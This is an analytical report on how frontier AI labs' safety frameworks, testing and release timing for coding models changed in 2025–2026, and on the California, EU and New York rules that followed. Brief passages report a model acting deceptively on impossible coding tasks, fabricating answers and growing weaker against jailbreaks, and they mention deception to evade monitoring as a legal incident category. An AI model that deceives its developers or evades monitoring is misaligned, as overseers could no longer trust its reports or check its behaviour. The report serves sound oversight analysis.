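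The public acknowledgement is the most useful of the conditions, because outsiders can check it and a company will hesitate to announce that it is weakening its safeguards. But OpenAI could avoid the announcement by applying much the same reasoning in its ordinary release decisions, where the conditions don't apply. In section 4.2, which covers those decisions, OpenAI tells the Safety Advisory Group to weigh "the baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models and their safeguards, when judging whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. The group could accept a safeguard partly because competitors have nothing better, and OpenAI would have no formal adjustment to announce.

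Neither passage had much practical effect in April 2025, because OpenAI required these safeguards only for models rated High or above, and by its own assessment it hadn't yet released one.

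## May 2025 to January 2026: Coding models every few weeks, and rules changed close to launch

On 22 May 2025, five weeks after OpenAI released o3, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, which it promoted mainly for coding. It was the first model Anthropic released under its stricter safeguards. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called the launch the first real test of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had edited that policy twice in the previous eight weeks.

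### Claude Opus 4 and the safety levels

Anthropic (2023) modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Level 1 covers systems that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to help an attacker much. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Each level adds stricter rules for releasing a model and protecting its weights from theft.

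In October 2024, Anthropic changed the levels from types of model to sets of safeguards. Separate capability thresholds now determine which set a model needs. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold for level 3 is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If Anthropic can't show that a model is well below this threshold, it must treat the model as having crossed it.

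In 2023 Anthropic left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before first training a level 3 model. A lab that writes its next tests in advance can't adjust them to suit a model it has already paid to train. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, 52 days before it launched Opus 4. It argued in the changelog that capability thresholds don't group neatly into levels, so the old approach would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

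On launch day, Lovely (2025) wrote in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. A spokesperson called the 2023 text outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although the changelog dates the promise's removal to March 2025. The company later added that its policy did define thresholds for level 4. The policy does describe one capability for which Anthropic expected to need level 4 safeguards, the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. But Lovely pointed out that the 2023 promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs, and the new policy had none.

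The word "quietly" is about half right. Anthropic explained the removal at the back of the policy, but on its public page of revisions, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

The second edit came on 14 May, eight days before the launch. The level 3 security standard requires Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but after the edit it excluded any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

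Anthropic argued that a biological attack becomes more likely mainly when large numbers of people can use an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, could make that happen more easily than theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added that relatively few employees could steal the weights. Critics doubted that the excluded group was small, since the policy gives no number and many engineers may be able to request access. A criminal gang could also take over one of their accounts. The same security standard also has to protect later, stronger models until they reach level 4, and those models will be more tempting to steal.

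The critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time. Anthropic may have met the old standard or relied on the temporary measures that its policy allows, but nobody outside the company could check.

Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed level 3 protection and was applying it as a precaution. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started the work early because it expected one of the models after Claude Sonnet 3.7 to need this protection. Separate AI classifiers monitored conversations and blocked dangerous material on weapons, two people had to approve access to the model's weights, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to smuggle out such a large file. The protections used computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions, so Anthropic accepted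 a commercial cost.

But calling the step a "precaution" makes it sound more voluntary than it was. Under the policy, failing to rule out the threshold creates the same duty as crossing it, and in internal tests Opus 4 had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models. The label also doesn't resolve the complaint about level 4. Anthropic had to rule out the need for level 4 safeguards before it released Opus 4, and the tests it promised in 2023 were meant for that purpose, although a literal reader could argue that the promise never applied because Anthropic never knowingly trained a level 3 model.

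Little evidence ties either edit to a competitor. In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic had even rejected a justification close to the one in OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, writing that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable. Lovely quotes a safety researcher at a leading lab who predicted in 2024 that competitive pressure would overwhelm voluntary rules as human-level AI came close, but that prediction was about the industry and doesn't explain why Anthropic rewrote a footnote in May 2025.

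### Eleven releases in 135 days

By late summer the labs were releasing coding models much faster. This table lists the main models that four of them offered for coding between August and December 2025. The dates for OpenAI's models from September onwards come from the system cards.

| Date | Model | Lab | Days since previous row | Days since the lab's previous model here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | – | – |
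| 7 August | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 2 | – |
| 28 August | Grok Code Fast 1 | xAI | 21 | – |
| 15 September | GPT-5-Codex | OpenAI | 18 | 39 |
| 29 September | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 14 | 55 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 50 | – |
| 18 November | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | 0 | 64 |
| 24 November | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 6 | 56 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 17 | 23 |
| 17 December | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 6 | 29 |
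| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI | 1 | 7 |

The releases came an average of 13.5 days apart, even without counting smaller ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The count overstates how often a lab built something substantially new. GPT-5.2-Codex, for example, is a further-trained version of a model that was a week old. Still, METR spent two weeks testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, slightly longer than the average interval. A lab that starts such a test only when its model is finished can expect a competitor to release a model before the results arrive.

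Fifteen of the 31 days from 18 November to 18 December were within three days of a launch by Google or Anthropic, so the dates alone are weak evidence of motive.

Anthropic's policy accommodates frequent releases by exempting small improvements from full assessment. A full assessment is required only if automated tests show an improvement equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in computing power, or if six months of refinements have accumulated. At one release about every 55 days, three models could fall within six months. But Anthropic measures from the last model it fully assessed, so small improvements add up across releases. OpenAI's rule for further-trained models lacks this protection because it depends only on whether there is reason to suspect a significant jump.

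In October 2024, after finishing one round of tests three days late, Anthropic extended its time limit between rounds from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a reasonable argument for fewer, deeper assessments, but it would be more convincing if the company had also slowed its releases.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was slower to publish than any of its rivals. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at competing labs, including Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, criticized it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. xAI dated its model card 20 August, 42 days after the launch, about twice as long as Google had taken with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight days later it released Grok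 Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast coding model, with a short card of its own. So xAI documented its minor model promptly and its flagship late, though the flagship carried more risk. Its promises were also weaker than Google's. xAI had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, which require a report for each significant release.

### What OpenAI tested again for each coding model

OpenAI published a card for each of its autumn coding models, an improvement on the GPT-4.1 release. The cards differ greatly in how much new testing they report. *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), which covers GPT-5-Codex, is a few pages long, while *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) has a full set of capability evaluations. OpenAI repeated most of those evaluations for GPT-5.2 in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and again a week later for GPT-5.2-Codex in *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System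 Card* (2025).

| | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Rating carried over from GPT-5 | Five tests | Four tests | Four tests |
| Cybersecurity | Below High, no scores | Three tests | Three tests | Three tests, one with new scenarios |
| Self-improvement | No result | Five tests | Four tests | Four tests |
| Resistance to hidden malicious instructions | Tested | Tested | Tested | No scores |
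| Outside testers | None named | Irregular, METR, Apollo Research | Irregular, Apollo Research | Irregular |

Irregular is a company that tests how well AI models can hack, and Apollo Research looks for deception and scheming.

For biology, carrying the rating over to GPT-5-Codex was sound. OpenAI already treated GPT-5 as High in that area and gave the coding version the same safeguards. If the extra training had made the new model slightly worse at biology, those safeguards would have been stricter than necessary. The old rating would have been dangerous only if the model had reached Critical, which training on programming tasks was unlikely to cause. The December results support this, since GPT-5.2-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5.2 on one of the biology tests, in which models look for errors in unpublished laboratory procedures.

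Carrying over a low rating is riskier than carrying over a high one, especially when the new training involves the ability being rated. OpenAI ran new hacking tests on GPT-5-Codex, and its Safety Advisory Group judged the model below High. The company reported "significant improvement" on two kinds of exercise but published no scores. It described the additional training data as emphasizing a human-like coding style, which gives readers little reason to expect a jump in hacking ability.

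OpenAI published some of the missing results 64 days later, in the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5 had failed all four of the simulated network attacks for which OpenAI listed a result, while GPT-5-Codex had passed two. OpenAI later described GPT-5-Codex, whose card was the shortest of these, as the start of a sharp rise in its models' hacking ability.

The lack of a self-improvement result is harder to excuse, because GPT-5-Codex was built for software engineering and OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is the equivalent of a capable research engineer. GPT-5-Codex was probably well below that threshold, since its more capable successor was too, but readers can't tell that from the card.

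GPT-5.2-Codex shows how much a coding version can differ from its base model after a week. On CVE-Bench, a test of finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, GPT-5.2 scored 11 percentage points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while GPT-5.2-Codex scored slightly above it. Reusing the base model's result would have understated the coding version's ability by more than 11 points. GPT-5.2-Codex also did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at resisting known jailbreaks. OpenAI accepted this because it didn't expect people to use the model for ordinary conversation. That is a weak reason, since someone who wants help with an attack can type the same jailbreak into a coding tool.

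### "Very capable" in cybersecurity, but not High

OpenAI studied past incidents and concluded that a severe cyberattack takes three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It tested for these skills with three proxy evaluations. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. CVE-Bench measures consistency, and the Cyber Range exercises simulate attacks on whole networks.

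OpenAI requires a model to excel at all three tests to count as High, but doesn't consider those scores sufficient because the exercises are easier than real attacks. The simulated networks have no defenders watching and little of the clutter of a real system. But OpenAI also treats its scores as a lower bound on a model's ability, so waiting for excellent results on every test could mean applying the safeguards late.

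OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity, but below its High level. The model solved six of the eight simulated attacks that had reported results and part of a seventh, but it fell short on consistency. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against a High rating. It also asked for harder tests, faster work on safeguards, and continued care to ensure that outside testers could draw out a model's full ability.

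Irregular's results show why that last request mattered. It found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max no better at hacking than GPT-5, and perhaps slightly worse. The new model solved 9 of 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, compared with 11 and 1 for GPT-5. But OpenAI credited much of the model's progress in its own tests to compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its working memory. Irregular had the tools to use compaction but didn't have time to experiment with them extensively. The most reassuring outside result therefore came from a test that only partly used compaction. OpenAI disclosed this itself, and it is the clearest sign in these four cards that a tester needed more time.

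METR had fewer problems. It received the background information it asked for, and it saw no significant gain when it tried compaction. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5. It also judged that further development over the next six months was unlikely to make such models dangerous through autonomy or automated AI research.

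On 10 December, OpenAI warned that it would now plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on capture-the-flag exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* noted that OpenAI gave no date for the first model to reach High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that the main reason for the warning was the models' ability to work for long periods, but that a well-defended network would easily detect the resulting brute-force attacks.

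The next day OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and stated in its card that the model had no "plausible chance" of reaching High in cybersecurity. This is compatible with the previous day's warning, which was about planning, while the card reported the results of finished tests. But OpenAI put GPT-5.2 at about the level of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and it had expected a High model to follow that one "in the near future". No "plausible chance" is an odd description of a model so close to the threshold. The wording also matters because the framework's rules apply only to deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold.

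When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on 18 December, it went back to calling its model "very capable" and again expected to reach High soon. The evidence for keeping the model below High was mixed but reasonable. The model got the best capture-the-flag score of any OpenAI model so far, but it passed 8 of 11 simulated attacks, one fewer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. One of the 8 was an attack no earlier model had solved, and GPT-5.2-Codex solved it in a way the test's designers hadn't intended. Irregular used compaction this time, and the model failed all of Irregular's more realistic multi-stage scenarios.

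OpenAI also held back part of the release, though its framework didn't require this for a model below High in cybersecurity. Paying ChatGPT users got GPT-5.2-Codex in OpenAI's own coding tools immediately. Businesses that wanted to build it into their software had to wait while the company worked on "safely enabling access", according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025). They got it in mid-January 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, which its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) dates to 5 February, 49 days after its predecessor.

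### The "code red" before GPT-5.2

Of the releases in these months, GPT-5.2 has the best evidence of competitive pressure, even though no rival in the table launched a model within five days of it. In early December, Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI was in a "code red", The Information and the Wall Street Journal reported. Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. Altman wanted staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising.

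The Verge then reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up in response to Google. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, disputed part of this. She said that the code red had helped by concentrating resources, but that the model had been in development for months and the memo was not why it came out that week.

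Both accounts can be true, because a company can work on a model for months and still move its launch up by a week or two. The reports name the competitor and describe a decision about the date, but they don't show that OpenAI cut a safety test. The employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, which could mean safer or just more useful.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 doesn't look like the product of a skipped procedure. The company ran its capability evaluations on the final versions, and two outside groups tested the model. But it also launched with some known faults:

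- The version for quick answers resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessor, scoring 0.878 instead of 0.976. OpenAI blamed part of the drop on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates.
- In coding tasks designed to be impossible, the reasoning version behaved deceptively 25.6% of the time, up from 17.6%. OpenAI considered some of these cases harmless, because the model had made an honest attempt at the wrong job.
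- When OpenAI removed the images from questions about images and demanded an answer in a strict format, the model made one up 88.8% of the time, up from 34.3%.

In a sample of real conversations, however, deception fell from 7.7% to 1.6%. Every lab releases models with known faults, and none of these faults comes near a capability threshold. OpenAI might have fixed some of them with two more weeks, which fits the employees' reported request, but its framework did not require it to wait.

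### The open-weight model that OpenAI postponed

Five months earlier, OpenAI had delayed its first release since GPT-2 of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The launch was due the following week when Altman announced that the team needed more time for safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). He gave no new date.

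Aidan Clark, who led the research, said "this one can't be deprecated", meaning OpenAI couldn't withdraw the model later. If testers find a fault in GPT-5.2 after its launch, OpenAI can block requests, retrain the model or switch it off. It can't do any of this to copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so it has to find dangerous abilities before release.

The delay also hurt OpenAI less than delaying a flagship would have. The open model was reportedly about as capable as o3-mini, an older and smaller system, and customers could keep buying OpenAI's better models while they waited. GPT-5.2 was the company's answer to Gemini 3, so every week of delay would have left Google ahead. The July decision therefore shows that OpenAI would miss a planned date when a mistake was irreversible and waiting did it little harm, but it is poor evidence of what the company would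 do with a flagship under pressure.

OpenAI released the open model on 5 August, a little over three weeks after the postponement. Before the release, it ran the fine-tuning test that version 2 of its framework reserves for open models. It trained a copy of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this copy did not reach the framework's High level.

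## July 2025 to January 2026: Voluntary promises become legal duties

Until the summer of 2025, a lab that broke a promise about testing or reporting risked little more than criticism. Over the following months, the EU and California gave such promises legal force. The EU's safety rules for the most advanced general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August, three days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. On 29 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In both places, labs still write their own safety frameworks, but the EU sets more requirements for their contents.

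### Which labs and models SB 53 covers

The statute, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

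The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning. The total for a coding version of a large general model therefore includes its base model's operations, and a lab can't exempt it by arguing that it added little training. OpenAI said it published no system card with GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". That claim would now depend on the operation count rather than the company's opinion of where the model ranked. Labs seldom publish these counts, so outsiders would struggle to check.

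The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded human control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". California's definition includes much smaller disasters than OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of people. But it is oddly narrow for hacking. If a criminal directs a coding model through an attack step by step, the attack probably falls outside the definition because a human is overseeing the model, even though this is an obvious way to misuse it.

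### A lab must follow the framework it writes

Large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. It must describe how they approach ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

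Suppose Lab A promises only that it "may consider" outside testing, then releases a coding model that no outsider has seen. Lab B promises that two outside groups will get at least 14 days to test every new model, but it ends their access after ten days because a rival is about to launch. Lab B has broken the law and Lab A has not, even though Lab B's model received more outside testing.

This gives a lab's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". In 2023, for example, OpenAI promised to test fine-tuned versions of its models. If SB 53 had been in force, the missing tests that the Financial Times reported could have exposed the company to a penalty. Under version 2 of its framework, which leaves the promise out, the same omission would be lawful. A lab that weakens its commitments still loses some reputation, because everyone can read the new version.

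Labs can also change their frameworks at any time and need not wait before launching a model. They must review the frameworks at least once a year and, after a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic loosened its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Under SB 53, it could have done the same and waited until 13 June, 22 days after the launch, to publish the change and its reasons. A court might decide that a lab has to follow the old version until it publishes the new one, but the statute does not settle this.

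### The report due at release

A large developer must publish a report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report summarizes the lab's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else the lab did to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Labs may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions where they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

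The deadline is the clearest improvement on the White House commitments, which had none. Google and xAI published the model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 late, which would now be a violation if the models were above the computing threshold. Google's argument that its release was "experimental" would probably fail. The law exempts a release only if the lab is sharing the model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it, and Google was promoting Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public.

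The phrase "substantially modified" gives labs more discretion. Each lab explains in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report, so a company that updates its coding model every few weeks sets its own threshold, which it must then apply consistently.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. But the state can now challenge in court a lab's claim in a system card that its safeguards meet its own rules. The first allegation of a violation came in February 2026, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

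### Incidents, whistleblowers and penalties

Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Few events qualify as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Large developers must also send the office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the public will get only an anonymized yearly summary of incidents, starting in 2027.

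The whistleblower rules may do more than the incident reports to expose hurried testing. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A frontier developer may not stop these employees from reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

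These protections don't cover talking to a newspaper, which is how the public learned that GPT-4o was tested for a week and o3 for days. An employee who reports a rushed test can't cite a violation if the lab never promised a minimum testing time, though the danger itself might be serious enough for the report to qualify for protection.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers, depend on how serious the violation is, and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million and required yearly outside audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly committee. Legislators dropped the higher maximum and the audits to ease opposition from industry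 groups, although Anthropic supported the bill. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have gone much further by forbidding the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

A million-dollar fine is small compared with what an early launch can bring in. If a four-week head start were worth $20 million to a lab (an invented figure), the lab would still profit even if it were certain to be fined. Bad publicity from a state lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent.

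### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety obligations on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission released the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for meeting these obligations. Companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

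Companies that sign this chapter (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) agree to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. They choose their own criteria, but for the main dangers, including hacking and loss of control, they must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one the model has not yet reached, and leave a safety margin. Their evaluations must be at least state of the art, and if no independent outsider took part, they must justify that. Lab A's vague promise would not meet these requirements, though it would be lawful in California.

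The lab has to finish its framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and it must give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. By the time of release, the lab must also give the AI Office access to a Model Report, unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. In it, the lab explains why it considers the risks acceptable, what would make that conclusion invalid, and how it decided to go ahead. The lab includes all evaluation results that bear on the risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each of those evaluations. It also describes the access and resources that internal and outside testers had, so the AI Office can learn if they had too little of either without relying on a leak.

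A lab can deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers the lab to be acting in good faith. The lab must also send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any development that materially changes the wider risks. This allows a delay of up to three weeks, about as long as Google took with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Code therefore allows a delay that helps a lab launch on time, provided the regulator already has the main argument for the model's safety.

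The rules on updates suit the way labs build coding models. If further training materially undermines a lab's earlier case for a model's safety, the lab must complete a new assessment and an updated report before it releases the change. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. OpenAI's decision in September 2025 to carry GPT-5's biology rating over to GPT-5-Codex would fit this rule. OpenAI would have to give the AI Office the hacking scores it left out of that model's card.

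Labs must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so a European official may learn far more about a launch than a reader of the system card. California relies mostly on public documents.

| | SB 53 | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
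| Main reader of the report | The public | The AI Office |
| Time to report stolen model weights | 15 days, if someone is hurt or killed | 5 days, if the breach is serious |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforcement begins | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 for new models |

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the European maximum is $300 million.

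For the first year that the EU's rules applied, the Commission could not enforce them. This gave labs time to work with the AI Office on meeting the standards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released all their coding models from August to December 2025 during that year. Older models, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, have until August 2027 to comply, as Hill (2025) reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines, according to Gao's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model taken off the market.

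The Commission needs staff to use those powers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in its AI safety unit. A few days before enforcement began, the unit that evaluates models had 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. In October, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, suggested that matching laws in two large states might better withstand a federal attempt to override them. Hochul signed the act in December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The act requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.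 The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to any launch in 2026.

### How much the frameworks promise

California's law holds large developers to their own frameworks, so it can be only as demanding as those documents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) from the group SaferAI scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible. A framework could score from 0%, for no mention, to 100% on each criterion, and firm commitments earned more than phrases such as "we may consider".

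Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20% and xAI 16%, while Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied its peers' best provision for each criterion would score 54%, so the labs could have promised much more without inventing new provisions. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, which makes it hard for a regulator to show that a lab has broken its word. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

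Stelling and colleagues found that several labs' safety commitments depend on how cautious their competitors are. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if rivals lacked equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the overall risk. It had rejected much the same reasoning in 2023. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0 of its framework. Together with OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, these provisions allowed all three leading coding labs to relax their safeguards if a rival did.

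Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the researchers were working, and both weakened some commitments without clear justification. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. The final text, from August 2025, says only that xAI "may" give vetted outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications, which would let them read documents but not test a model. xAI also changed a commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify".

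xAI also removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company had launched in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, according to an assessment that Stelling and colleagues cite. The sequence looks bad, since xAI dropped the limits after its model had passed them. In its defence, the February text was a draft, and a lab may discover that its first thresholds were too low to indicate real danger. xAI didn't make that case clearly, so outsiders can't tell whether it had learned something or was clearing an obstacle. Nothing in the two texts links the change to a competitor. Under SB 53, a large developer that made such an edit today would owe the public a justification within 30 days, although the law sets no standard for how convincing it must be.

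Google DeepMind's revision matters especially for coding models. Version 2.0 described one dangerous level of ability in AI research as speeding up progress substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0 replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", which leaves much more room to dispute whether a model has reached that level.

### Whether companies kept their word

A company with a strong written framework may not follow it. xAI scored 75% for its commitment to tell the public about its risk assessments, yet it released Grok 4 without a model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they score what a company writes, they may overrate one that ignores its promises and underrate one that does careful work without describing it. A lab could also score well for having thresholds even if it set them too high to catch anything.

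Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to measuring conduct in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and applied them to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. Two researchers separately scored every answer, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed in about 76% of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

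The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies were weakest on protecting their model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which doesn't match its scores for the individual companies.) They also did poorly at rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to sell them.

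A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence that a company kept its promise, though it may have done so. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never agreed to publish proof, and labs have good reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights. The commitments were also vaguely worded, which caused much of the initial disagreement between the two scorers. Wang and colleagues note that the White House changed the scope within two months. For the eight companies that signed in September 2023, the commitments covered models more powerful than each company's own best model, which avoids the dispute over what "currently released models" meant for the first seven.

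Both studies have a larger limitation for judging hurried launches. None of Wang and colleagues' 30 questions concerns timing, so a safety report published three weeks after the model gets the same score as one published on the day. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index combines 33 indicators from six areas of company practice into a broad grade and doesn't isolate whether a lab kept its promises. Wang and colleagues also excluded leaks and press reports, which they considered fairer because each company then controlled its own score by deciding what to publish. As a result, OpenAI's score, the highest in their study, was unaffected by its testers having squeezed the GPT-4o evaluations into one week that same year.

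## February 2026: GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

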